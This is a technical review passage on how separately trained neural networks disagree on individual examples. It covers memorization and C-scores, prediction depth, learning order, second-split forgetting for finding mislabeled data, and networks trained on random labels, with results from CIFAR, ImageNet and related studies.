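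Examples have to be withheld from the start of training. Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on the whole dataset, kept its internal representations, and retrained only the last layer on 70% subsets. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The representations had already been trained on the images withheld from the last layer.

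*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that Feldman and Zhang's score directly measures generalization, meaning how well the rest of the data predicts a label, rather than memorization itself. The paper compares recomputed scores for CIFAR-100 with how accurately networks learn random labels attached to the same images. The memorization scores form two clusters, the random-label measure follows roughly a bell curve, and the two do not correlate. The criticism is fair if the aim is to measure how much a network can store. It matters less for studying disagreement, because the useful part of the experiment is the predictions from models that never saw the example.

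### The two ends of the C-score ranking

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues extended the method in 2021 to show how accuracy on a withheld example changes with the amount of training data. For each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained 2,000 models at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training set, for a total of 18,000 models per dataset. Estimating the same curves for CIFAR-10 without sharing models between examples would have taken more than two trillion models. For ImageNet, they had enough compute for only one subset size, and trained 2,000 models on 70% of the data.

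The highest-ranked images are those that networks classify correctly even after training on a small part of the data. On ImageNet, these are mostly close-up, centered photographs that resemble many others in their class. Classes vary in uniformity. Pictures of the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid, are nearly all regular, while the "projectile" class is very diverse. Most classes have a large group of similar images and a tail of rare, ambiguous ones.

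The images at the bottom stay difficult however much data the networks receive. Even with 90% of the training set, the share of models that predict the given label is sometimes below chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10's ten classes. In those cases, the other training images lead networks away from the given label, though not necessarily toward the same wrong one.

A low C-score can have several causes. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked training images from SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. Test accuracy improved at first, then fell once they had removed about 10,000 images. They suggest that mislabeled images rank lowest, followed by rare but correctly labeled images that are useful to keep. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer labeling errors, removing low-ranked images was no better than removing random ones. *APEX* (2026) adds that more data can reduce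 a model's uncertainty about a valid but atypical example, but not the uncertainty caused by noise.

The ranking of examples by C-score is stable even though individual predictions vary. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues split their models into halves and computed C-scores from each, the rankings had a correlation of 0.9996. Rankings from different convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 had correlations above 0.91. Which images are difficult therefore depends mainly on the data and the type of network, even if a particular run's prediction for a difficult image may be due to chance. The researchers describe regularity as a relation between an example and the rest of the dataset, so a regular example on its own would be no different from an outlier.

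### Shared errors and scattered errors

To tell whether runs agree on a withheld example, researchers have to record which label each run predicts as well as whether it is correct. Baldock and colleagues did this in 2021 on four image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST). For each dataset and each of three architectures, they trained 250 models on random 90% subsets, so each image was withheld from about 25 models. They used those models' predictions to find the image's consensus class and its consensus-consistency, the share of those models that predicted that class.

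They then related this agreement to how a single network processes the image. At selected layers, they found the 30 training images whose representations were closest to the input's and took a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. It is 0 if the vote matches from the raw pixels onward, and it reaches its maximum if the vote keeps changing until the last layer.

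An ordinary metal kettle might have mostly kettles as neighbors from the second layer to the last, which gives it a depth of about 2. A kettle half hidden behind a toaster might have teapots as neighbors in the middle of the network and kettles only near the output, so its depth would be much greater.

Across all the datasets and architectures, the lower bound on a withheld image's consensus-consistency decreased linearly with its average prediction depth. Nearly all runs agreed on images with a small depth, while agreement on images with a large depth could be high or low. Baldock and colleagues observed this relationship but did not prove it. The slope differed between datasets because networks reach their predictions in fewer layers on easier tasks.

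A lower bound on consensus-consistency also puts an upper bound on disagreement. If 24 of the 25 runs trained without an image give it the same label, the chance that two randomly chosen runs differ is less than 8%. Small prediction depth therefore rules out much disagreement, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. Baldock and colleagues found that, among images whose consensus class differed from the given label, those with a small prediction depth had C-scores near 0 because the runs had repeatedly given them the same wrong label.

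Prediction depth can also change when the image is in the training set, because the network then has to connect it with its given label. The researchers compared the two depths and identified four extreme types of image, which the table shows with examples from the CIFAR-10 "bird" class.

| Type | Depth when withheld | Depth when in the training set | Examples | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
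| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds | High |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue background, which resemble airplanes | High, usually on a wrong label |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches | Low |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird | Low |

The flying birds and the ostriches both tend to have low C-scores, but runs disagree more about the ostriches. Most runs classify the flying birds as airplanes, so two runs rarely disagree about them. The label a run gives an ostrich depends more on the run's training subset and seed. Many images fall between these two extremes.

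Mislabeled images fall into the same group as the flying birds. Baldock and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomized. The earlier layers still grouped the mislabeled images with images of their original class, and only the later layers connected them with their false labels. If such an image is withheld, the network isn't trained on its false label and usually assigns it to the class it visibly belongs to.

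A mislabeled image, like the watering can labeled "kettle", can therefore have the highest possible memorization score even when the runs that never saw it agree on a different label. This means that counting memorized examples overstates how many of them those runs disagree on. The 18,099 memorized images in CIFAR-100 must include some that the runs disagree on and some that they agree on, but the scores alone do not show how many there are of each.

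Intermediate scores are more informative about disagreement. If an image has a score of 0.25 for an interpolating network, two runs trained without it must disagree on it at least 37.5% of the time. A score close to 1 puts almost no limit on the rate.

Shared errors are not reliable evidence of bad labels either. The flying bird is correctly labeled but looks like something else. Baldock and colleagues warn that networks process mislabeled images much like correctly labeled ones that look mislabeled, and rare subgroups much like truly ambiguous images. A filter designed to remove noisy labels could therefore remove unusual but valid examples.

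For the 100 images most like the ostriches, the network's final answer was correct 25% of the time, while a vote among neighbors at the fourth layer was correct 98% of the time. For most of these images, later layers had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The improvement is partly due to how the images were chosen, because a low depth in training already means that early layers place an image with its own class. Still, the result shows that scattered answers do not always mean that an image lacks useful information.

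Baldock and colleagues used the same models to choose the consensus class and to measure agreement with it. This biases consensus-consistency upward, because with about 25 predictions per image, chance alone will give one label a lead. They acknowledge the bias and do not expect it to change their conclusions.

### Separating the training data from the seed

Models trained on different subsets also have different seeds, so in these experiments disagreement can come from either the data or the seed. Suppose the hen-shaped kettle has one lookalike in the dataset, and a run that withholds the kettle classifies it correctly only if the lookalike is in its training subset. If each subset contains 70% of the data, 70% of these runs get the kettle right. Its memorization score is 0.3, and if the other runs all label it a jug, two runs disagree on it 42% of the time. The seed has no effect on the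 answer here, so two runs trained on the same data would always agree.

Another image could have the same figures because every run has a 70% chance of getting it right, whatever subset it trained on. The estimator's output would be identical for the two images, but runs that differ only in their random seed would disagree on just the second one.

Separating the two effects requires several seeds for each subset. Let *p*ₛ be the share of seeds that give the correct label after training on subset *S*, and let *p* be its average over subsets. For two labels,

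2*p*(1 − *p*) = 2 × average of *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) + 2 × variance of *p*ₛ

The left side is the disagreement between runs that differ in both subset and seed. The first term on the right is the disagreement between runs on the same subset with different seeds, and the second is the disagreement added by changing the subset. The variance cannot be negative, so models trained on different subsets disagree, on average, at least as much as models that differ only in seed.

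In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, pairs of models trained on separate images disagreed only about 5 percentage points more often than pairs that differed only in their initial weights. Most of the disagreement therefore occurred even when the data stayed the same. Changing only the data order had almost the same effect as changing the initial weights, and changing the initial weights added nothing once the data differed. Overlapping subsets should add even less disagreement than separate datasets, and any two random 70% subsets share about 70% of their images.

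*Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015) offers similar evidence from small ensembles of image classifiers. The members of each ensemble had different initial weights, different resamples of the training data with the same initial weights, or both. Resampling produced less accurate ensembles than new initial weights alone. The share of images that at least one member classified correctly stayed nearly the same, so new initial weights seem to have provided as much useful variety as resampled data.

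Other experiments found a larger effect from the data. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer on ten resampled training sets, using ten seeds for each. In wide networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the data accounted for more of the variance in the networks' outputs than the seed did. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) describes a similar comparison for networks that predict numbers. One group of 50 networks trained on the same target values and another on randomly redrawn ones. With fewer than 5,000 training points, the targets caused more variation than training did.

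Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured both effects on simulated patients whose true risk they knew. They retrained each type of model 100 times with new data and 100 times with only the seed changed. For each patient, they recorded the width of the range containing the middle 95% of predicted risks. The table shows the results for a neural network with two hidden layers and 500 training patients.

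| Patient's true risk | Range with new training data | Range with only a new seed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 20.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 20–30% | 41.1 points | 9.9 points |
| 40–50% | 49.1 points | 13.7 points |
| 80–90% | 32.3 points | 5.7 points |

In these results, the seed's effect is less than a third of the effect of new data, although Miller and Blume describe the two as comparable in size. A range of almost 14 points from the seed alone is still large for a medical decision. Both effects were greatest for patients whose true risk in the simulation was near 50%, which makes them inherently ambiguous examples.

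Predicted probabilities sometimes varied between runs without changing the treatment decision. In real data from heart attack patients, 7% of whom died within 30 days, predictions varied most for high-risk patients. The treatment threshold was also about 7%, so many of these patients stayed above it in every run.

These studies may conflict for several reasons. Those that found a larger role for the data used simpler networks, smaller datasets or both, and they measured variation in numerical outputs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues used a deep convolutional network and counted changes in the predicted label. When a dataset has only a few hundred examples, drawing a new sample can change the overall pattern in the training data, as Prastalo and Jablonka also found for small chemistry datasets. With many thousands of examples, a new sample mostly changes which rare examples are present.

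That last effect matters most for atypical examples. The data's average contribution over a test set can be small even if the predictions for a few images depend on whether one similar image was in the training set. Measuring this directly would require training with several seeds on each of many subsets and recording every prediction. Baldock and colleagues came closest. For each dataset, they trained a separate set of 25 networks on the full training set with different seeds. The prediction depth of a test image in one network predicted how consistently the other 24 classified it. Depth is therefore related to disagreement both when only the seed changes and when the subset also changes.

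Estimates of a single training example's effect are also sensitive to the seed. *f-INE* (2025) compares influence scores from three training runs and introduces a method whose scores vary 64% less, relative to their size, than those of LESS, an existing method. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring an example's effect on the whole distribution of outputs across runs, since an example can change that distribution without changing its average. Memorization and influence scores compare only average accuracies. If every run misclassifies a withheld image, for example, adding a training image might move the runs from nine different wrong answers to a single one. Accuracy would stay at zero, so the influence score would be zero even though the runs no longer disagreed.

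## Comparing how and when each run learns an example

Two interpolating runs that both trained on the hen-shaped kettle eventually give it the same label, but one may get it right from the fifth epoch and the other only from the sixtieth. Researchers have to follow the runs during training to see this difference. If every run learns an example at about the same time, its label probably follows from patterns that all of them pick up early, whereas if the times vary widely, each run has probably fitted the example in its own way.

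### A shared order on real datasets

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, measured how similar the order of learning is across runs. They trained a new set of networks from scratch for each training length. For each example, they then calculated the share of networks in each set that classified it correctly, which they called true-positive agreement.

Suppose the networks are 60% accurate after some number of epochs. If they all learn the examples in the same order, the share of networks that classify an example correctly is 1 for about 60% of the examples and 0 for the rest. If each network learns in its own order, the share is close to 0.6 for almost every example.

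Real networks learned examples in nearly the same order. Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet. Within a few epochs, the share of copies that classified an image correctly was near 0 or near 1 for most images, and further training moved images from the lower group to the upper one. For simulated classifiers with the same accuracy but independent errors, the shares clustered around the average accuracy instead. When the real networks misclassified an image, they also tended to give it the same wrong label.

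Averaging an example's share over all training lengths gives its accessibility score, which is high if networks learn the example early. Two separate sets of 13 ResNet-50s produced accessibility scores with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another modern design, and still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older network with almost twice ResNet-50's error rate. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then harder ones.

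The order in which networks learn examples does not depend much on which training images they see. When the researchers divided Fashion-MNIST into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained a set of networks on each part, all the sets learned the shared test images in nearly the same order. Some of this order comes from networks learning some whole classes before others. In a dataset of five kinds of small mammal, networks used only a few of the labels early in training, and the only images they all agreed on came from two classes.

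The shared order seems to come from the combination of neural networks and natural data. AdaBoost, an older method that adds simple classifiers one at a time, learned CIFAR-10 examples in an order whose correlation with the networks' order was only 0.35. Networks also did not share an order on some artificial datasets, including one of striped patches in 12 overlapping classes and one of points from two overlapping clouds of random numbers.

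*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) offers a gradient-based explanation for why networks learn some examples earlier than others. An example's gradient is the direction in which it pushes the weights at a training step. When many examples push in similar directions, one step improves the predictions for all of them, so networks should learn them early. Consistent with this, the ImageNet examples that ResNet-50 reliably learned early had better-aligned gradients than those it learned late. However, specially constructed initial weights can make easy examples much harder to learn, so the order is not fixed.

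### The dispute over random labels

If common patterns produce the shared order, that order should disappear when the labels are unrelated to the images. Hacohen and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels of the small-mammal images. The networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but during training the share of networks that classified each image correctly now had a single peak around their average accuracy. They concluded that networks memorize random labels in different orders.

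*When Deep Classifiers Agree* reports the opposite result. Its five networks learned random labels more slowly than real ones, but once their accuracy began to rise, they agreed on many of the images they had learned. The paper explicitly disagrees with Hacohen and colleagues and attributes the agreement to the structure of the images.

The two experiments differed in almost every respect:

| | Hacohen and colleagues | *When Deep Classifiers Agree* |
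|---|---|---|
| Images | 2,500 small mammals in 5 classes | CIFAR-10, with 10 classes |
| Networks | 100 small convolutional networks | 5 DenseNets with 121 layers |
| Measure | Share of networks correct on each image | Images that all networks get right, divided by images that at least one gets right |
| Main comparison | Independent classifiers of equal accuracy | The minimum overlap that the accuracies force |
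| Change for random labels | No dropout | Initial learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1 |

The choice of comparison could explain much of the conflict. For five networks that are each 80% accurate, the forced minimum is zero, but if their errors were independent, all five would still be correct on about 33% of the images (0.8⁵). Agreement above the minimum is therefore not enough to show a shared order. The appendix of *When Deep Classifiers Agree* reports more agreement than this chance level, but its description of the comparison does not mention the random-label runs.

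Hacohen and colleagues' figures are also consistent with a weak shared order with random labels. They scored how strongly the shares gather at two extremes, with 0 meaning that every share takes one of two values. With the real mammal labels, the score was at most 0.22. With random labels, it never fell below 1.07 on the training images. If 100 networks were independent and had the same chance of being right on every image, the expected score would be 1.98 at any accuracy. The lowest random-label score is therefore far above the scores for real labels, where the shared order is strong, but also well below the score expected under full independence. This is only a hint of a weak order, because the score becomes unreliable when nearly all the predictions are correct.

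An earlier experiment points to a similar middle position. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a simple network for one epoch from 100 different initializations and data orders, and recorded how often the runs misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the runs got many examples consistently right and many others consistently wrong, while random examples differed much less in how often they were misclassified.

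When Arpit and colleagues replaced the images with noise, the examples differed about as much as if each one's results were 100 tosses of the same biased coin, so all the examples seemed equally difficult. When they kept the images but randomized the labels, the examples differed more than chance would produce. They took this as a sign that networks still used some shared patterns. For instance, a few similar images may receive the same random label by chance, and networks could learn that group sooner than the rest.

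Such coincidences are more likely in a large dataset, which may also explain why agreement appeared on CIFAR-10 but not on 2,500 mammals. Some images may be easier to memorize under any label because they stand out. The lower learning rate and the different architecture may matter too. Deciding between these explanations would require computing both measures on the same runs and comparing the results with those of independent classifiers of equal accuracy.

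Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example affected the network's later loss, the error that training tries to reduce. In a small experiment with 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only some of the real examples had a large effect, while nearly all the random ones did. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and do not fit real data by memorizing each example separately.

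Later evidence does not support dividing training into two separate phases, as the phrase "patterns first" can suggest. *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021) describes training on MNIST with 20,000 randomly labeled digits. The difficult examples contributed strongly to the weight updates throughout training, so the network was learning easy and difficult examples at the same time, but the easy ones faster.

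### Why average rankings are stable and single runs are not

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* that single runs do not rank examples in nearly the same way, despite the correlation of 0.99 between two sets of networks. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, 40 times on CIFAR-10 and calculated several example-difficulty scores in each run. These included the average loss during training, the number of times the network forgot an example, and the epoch from which it always classified the example correctly.

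Most of these scores varied more between runs for hard examples than for easy ones. Easy examples still changed rank, because their scores were so close together that a small change could move one past many others. The scores of hard examples were further apart, but also noisier. As a result, most examples had inconsistent ranks, whatever their difficulty.

Averaging over five runs still left considerable noise. When Kwok and colleagues compared two such averages, the median example moved in rank by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The 95% confidence interval for the change in rank was 10% to 40% of the dataset. If a researcher used the averages to split the data into easy and hard halves, 5% to 20% of the examples would switch halves between the two sets of runs.

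Yet the different scores mostly measured the same thing. Kwok and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that capture the most variation between examples. The first combination weighted every score almost equally and accounted for about 85% of the variation. They interpreted it as a common notion of difficulty.

The scores can agree with each other even though individual runs differ, because the researchers averaged each score over all 40 runs before the analysis, which removed most of what was particular to a single run. The 85% therefore describes how similar the averaged scores are to each other, not how well one run predicts another. When the researchers ranked examples by the common component itself, the ranks changed between sets of runs about as much as they did for a typical score.

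A simple model makes the effect of averaging clearer. Suppose an example's score in one run is its average difficulty plus a deviation that is independent from run to run. If two single runs have a correlation of *r*, two averages over *n* runs have a correlation of

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.52 between seeds for learning time, the epoch from which a network always classifies an example correctly. With *r* = 0.52, the formula gives a correlation of 0.84 between averages over 5 runs and 0.98 between averages over 40. A ranking averaged over many runs can therefore be almost perfectly reproducible even though any two runs agree only moderately.

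Hacohen and colleagues recorded whether networks had learned each image by a given epoch, a coarse measure that mostly separates easy images from hard ones. Networks may learn thousands of images within the same few epochs, and the order among those images can change from run to run without changing the broad split between easy and hard.

The run-to-run differences are more than measurement noise. Kwok and colleagues found that, for closely related scores such as training loss and training accuracy, one score from a single run predicted the other score from that run better than it predicted the other score's average across runs. An image with unusually high loss in one run therefore tends to have unusually low accuracy in that run too. The image was harder for that network, though it may have been easier for other copies.

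Architecture also consistently changes the difficulty of some images. Kwok and colleagues selected the eight images whose scores differed most reliably between architectures. For most scores, one run's values for these images were enough to tell perfectly whether the network was a ResNet or a VGG, another convolutional architecture. The eight images were visibly harder than those whose difficulty stayed the same. This complicates any comparison of individual examples between models, since a change may come partly from the seed and partly from the architecture.

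### Using scattered learning times to find wrong labels

Researchers can use the variation between runs to find mislabeled examples. In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) gave some training images wrong labels and followed ensembles of networks through training. The networks learned the correctly labeled images at similar times, but learned the wrong labels later on average and at different times from one another.

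For the wrongly labeled images, the share of networks that had learned the given label was much closer to what would be expected if the networks learned independently. This fits Hacohen and colleagues' result for random labels, although here the wrong labels were mixed with correct ones. Agreement across the whole training set can fall partway through training, when the networks begin to memorize the wrong labels, and rise again later.

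Runs can learn an example at scattered times even if runs trained without it would mostly agree on it. For example, runs learn the watering can's wrong label at scattered times, but runs trained without the image rarely disagree about it.

Shwartz and colleagues turned their observation into a method called DisagreeNet. It works as follows:

1. Train several networks and record which examples each one classifies correctly after every epoch.
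2. For each example, average the share of correct networks over all epochs. The result is low if the networks learn the example late or at widely different times.
3. Fit two overlapping curves to the distribution of these averages and divide the examples where the curves cross.
4. Treat the lower group as mislabeled and use its size to estimate how many labels are wrong.

The table shows how well the method identified wrong labels with different numbers of networks. The F1 score combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that the method finds. A perfect score is 1. Random errors replace a label with any other class, while systematic errors always replace a given class with the same wrong one.

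| Dataset and wrong labels | 1 network | 2 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% random | 0.605 | 0.770 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% systematic | 0.355 | 0.469 | 0.814 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random | 0.225 | 0.855 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% systematic | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.620 |

One network was enough when CIFAR-10 had many random errors, because the wrong labels were learned late and could be identified by that alone. Extra networks helped most when errors were few, or when they were systematic and uncommon, but hardly helped with 40% systematic errors in CIFAR-100.

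An example's average falls both when networks learn it late and when they learn it at different times, so these results do not fully separate the two effects. To isolate the second, Shwartz and colleagues compared correctly and wrongly labeled images that some network in the ensemble had learned at about the same time. They attribute the method's success with systematic errors to agreement rising more slowly on the wrongly labeled images, because the other networks learn them at more varied times.

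Real labeling mistakes were harder to detect. On Animal-10N, a set of photographs of easily confused animals, the method estimated that 7.8% of the labels were wrong, close to the presumed 8%. But on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images, it estimated 17%, while earlier work had estimated 38%. People tend to mislabel images that look like another class, so networks may learn many of these mistakes as if they were ordinary patterns.

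### Second-split forgetting

Another weakness of using learning time to detect wrong labels is that networks also learn rare but correctly labeled examples late. Maini and colleagues tried to separate rare examples from mislabeled ones by measuring how quickly a network forgets each example.

To measure second-split forgetting time, researchers randomly divided the training data into two halves and trained a network on the first until it classified every example in that half correctly. They then trained it on the second half alone and kept testing it on the first. An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never classifies it correctly again.

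In the kettle dataset, the second half would contain many correctly labeled watering cans. Training on them makes the network less likely to predict "kettle" for the mislabeled watering can, so it should forget that label quickly. Few images in the second half resemble the hen, so training on them should have little effect on the network's prediction for it, and the network should retain the hen's label for longer. Maini and colleagues proved a version of this result for a simplified linear model. That model eventually forgets rare examples too, but only long after the mislabeled ones.

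To test the effect of rarity in real images, the researchers combined the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, each containing five original classes with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Averaged over 20 random versions of this dataset, the size of an image's original class was strongly related to learning time but had little relation to forgetting time. When the researchers instead gave 10% of CIFAR-10's images wrong labels, the network learned many of the mislabeled images at the same time as correctly labeled ones but forgot them much sooner.

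The next table compares how well different measures detected such wrong labels, using AUC. This is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen mislabeled example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labeled one. A random ranking would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Learning time | Share of first-half epochs correct | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
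| Imagenette (a small part of ImageNet) | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

Forgetting time beat learning time on all four datasets, but other single measures sometimes did better. On CIFAR-100, the share of first-stage epochs in which the network classified an example correctly beat forgetting time. On CIFAR-10, the network's average confidence in the given label scored 0.947, slightly above forgetting time. Combining learning time and forgetting time matched or beat each measure used alone, which suggests that the two times carry different information.

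The method also found labeling mistakes that nobody had planted. Maini and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model, on a dataset of film-review sentences labeled as positive or negative. The sentences BERT forgot first included "Lacks depth", which the dataset labels as positive.

Forgetting time was more consistent between runs than learning time. The correlation between seeds was 0.81 for forgetting time and 0.52 for learning time. Between architectures, the correlation for forgetting time was 0.63, rising to 0.85 for the examples that networks forgot first. One reason may be that when networks forget a mislabeled example depends on how strongly the second half of the data contradicts its label, and every run in the comparison trains on the same data.

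The measure depends on the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, a large network can learn the new half without forgetting the old one. If it is too high, the network may forget almost everything. Maini and colleagues found that the results were robust at ordinary rates, such as the one they used in the first stage.

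## Networks trained on random labels

Networks trained on a real dataset learn common patterns and memorize exceptions at the same time, so it is hard to know which of the two makes them disagree on an unseen image. Researchers can remove the patterns by replacing every training label with a random one. A network can then fit the labels only by memorizing them, because no rule links them to the images.

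With ten classes, a network trained on random labels predicts the original label of an unseen image about 10% of the time. If it fits every training label, the average memorization score is about 0.9. Two such networks could still agree. If the training set labels a ginger cat "truck", both networks might call other ginger cats trucks. Agreement beyond chance would have to come from the way the networks learn or from structure in the images.

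To test this, researchers must give every run the same random labels. If each run had its own, two runs would agree on 10% of unseen images only because their labels were unrelated. That rate would match their accuracy, as *Distributional Generalization* predicts. Runs that share random labels could agree on every unseen image or on hardly any.

### Twenty networks in each of three conditions

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions. Networks in the same condition differed only in their initial weights. Each network trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or on random substitutes for them, for up to 100 epochs, stopping early if it fitted the labels almost perfectly.

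| Condition | Training inputs | Training labels | Predictions on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | Photographs | Original | Little disagreement |
| Random labels | Photographs | Random, the same for all 20 networks | Confident, with strong disagreement |
| Random pixels | Random pixel values | Original, but unrelated to the new inputs | Confident, with disagreement close to that of independent choices |

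To measure disagreement, they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities that networks assign to all the labels. It builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A prediction's entropy is 0 if the network gives one label all the probability, and highest if it gives every label the same probability. The divergence is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

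Attri and Guth scaled both quantities so that complete uncertainty among ten labels equals 10. If ten networks are certain that an image shows a cat and ten others are certain that it shows a dog, the average prediction is half cat and half dog, which has an entropy of 3.0. Each network's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 3.0. If all 20 networks instead give cat and dog a probability of one half each, the average prediction is the same, but each network's own entropy is also 3.0, so the divergence is 0. The divergence therefore measures disagreement between the networks and excludes doubt that they all share.

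With true labels, the divergence stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged on the training images for a while, then agreed almost perfectly once they had memorized those images. On the test images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training continued, while their accuracy stayed near chance. The gap between training and test behavior was even larger with random pixels.

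Part of this rise reflects how the measure works. The divergence cannot exceed 10 minus the networks' average entropy, so it cannot be high when the networks are unsure. Growing confidence raises this limit, but the divergence would have fallen toward zero if the networks had become confident in the same labels.

Attri and Guth also calculated the divergence expected from 20 equally confident networks if each network's most probable label were picked independently at random. For completely certain networks, this value is about 8.9 rather than 10, because 20 random picks rarely spread evenly over ten labels. The divergence of networks trained on random pixels closely followed this reference, while that of networks trained on random labels stayed below it.

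The shortfall could mean that networks trained on random labels still share a weak tendency on real photographs. But Attri and Guth also report that the label predicted for a test image is uniformly distributed across initializations. If that holds for each image separately, every label is equally likely, and two runs disagree on 90% of test images. This is hard to reconcile with the shortfall, though the reference describes idealized networks and does not test independence. Counting how often pairs of runs choose the same label for each image would show whether any shared tendency remains.

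### Why the networks do not share a lookup table

The 20 networks disagree strongly on test images, so they can't all be memorizing in the same simple way, as lookup tables with one shared measure of similarity. Such a table stores each training image with its label and gives a new image the label of the most similar stored one, which is the nearest-neighbor method. The training set and the measure of similarity determine every prediction, so the networks would agree on every test image, even though about 90% of their answers would be wrong.

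Each network could still have its own measure of similarity, shaped by its initial weights. Random labels would then exaggerate small differences between the networks. Suppose two networks match each test image to a similar training image, and their matches are the same for half of the test images. For the other half, the two matched training images have random labels that agree only 10% of the time, so the networks disagree on 45% of all test images. With true labels, two training images similar to a cat photograph are usually both cats, so a different match would rarely change the prediction. Strong disagreement under random labels therefore doesn't prove that the networks organize images in very different ways.

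A lookup table with a separate entry for each image also conflicts with how fast networks memorize. In a second experiment, Attri and Guth made 240 training runs with different amounts of data and network widths. If a network stored each example separately, the number of times it had to see an example would not depend on how many others there were. They found instead that networks needed fewer passes through larger datasets. For the network size in the main experiment, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy on *n* examples was roughly

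*a* + *b*/*n*

With random labels, *a* was 34.7 and *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000. These values give just under 60 epochs for 3,125 images but only about 36 for 50,000.

A larger dataset also means more weight updates in each epoch, which could explain why networks needed fewer epochs. Attri and Guth therefore repeated the runs with larger batches and higher learning rates for larger datasets, which kept the number of updates per epoch about the same. Networks still memorized random labels in fewer epochs when the dataset was larger. With random pixels, this effect disappeared for the larger datasets. They ran each setting only once, and the cause of the effect is unknown.

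### Earlier comparisons of memorizing networks

The finding that memorizing networks differ on unseen inputs predates this experiment. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and five with the same shuffled labels, until all ten had almost no training error. They then compared the networks layer by layer.

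Morcos and colleagues compared networks using canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units in one network's layer that rise and fall together with weighted sums of the units in another's. Two layers count as similar if they carry the same information, even if their units mix it differently. They gave more weight to the sums that accounted for more of a layer's activity.

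On the training images, early layers were about equally similar in all the networks, probably because any image classifier needs to detect edges and other simple features. Later layers were much more similar among the networks trained on true labels than among those trained on random labels. Although the memorizing networks had fitted the same random labels, they differed from each other as much as they differed from the networks trained on true labels.

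As expected, the output layers were nearly identical within each group on the training images. On test images, only the networks trained on true labels had similar outputs. Attri and Guth's result confirms this with four times as many networks per group and a direct comparison of predicted probabilities.

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, compared networks on generated images. They used a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images resembling its training set, and adjusted its input until the resulting image made one classifier as confident as possible in a chosen class. They then gave the image to a second classifier and measured how much its predicted probabilities differed from the first one's.

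Gu and Tresp compared one classifier with three others: a copy with a different seed, a deeper version and a network of another architecture. The four networks made nearly the same predictions for these images after training on true labels, but very different predictions after training on the same random labels. Even the two copies that differed only in their seeds disagreed greatly after training on random labels. Data augmentation and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did not change this. Gu and Tresp concluded that networks have "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize".

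The first half of that slogan is too strong. The generated images were the ones a classifier labeled most confidently, such as very clear ships and birds, and separate runs are most likely to agree on such images. Networks trained on true labels still disagree on ordinary test images. Summers and Dinneen's pairs of networks, for example, differed on more than a tenth of them. The evidence for the second half is better, because the random-label networks disagreed even on images that one of them classified with great confidence.

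### Mixing wrong labels with correct ones

Fully random labels may be a poor guide to real datasets, which have some wrong labels among many correct ones. Gu and Tresp tested intermediate cases by randomizing different shares of the labels. The networks became less similar as the randomized share grew, so the difference between learning and memorizing is a matter of degree.

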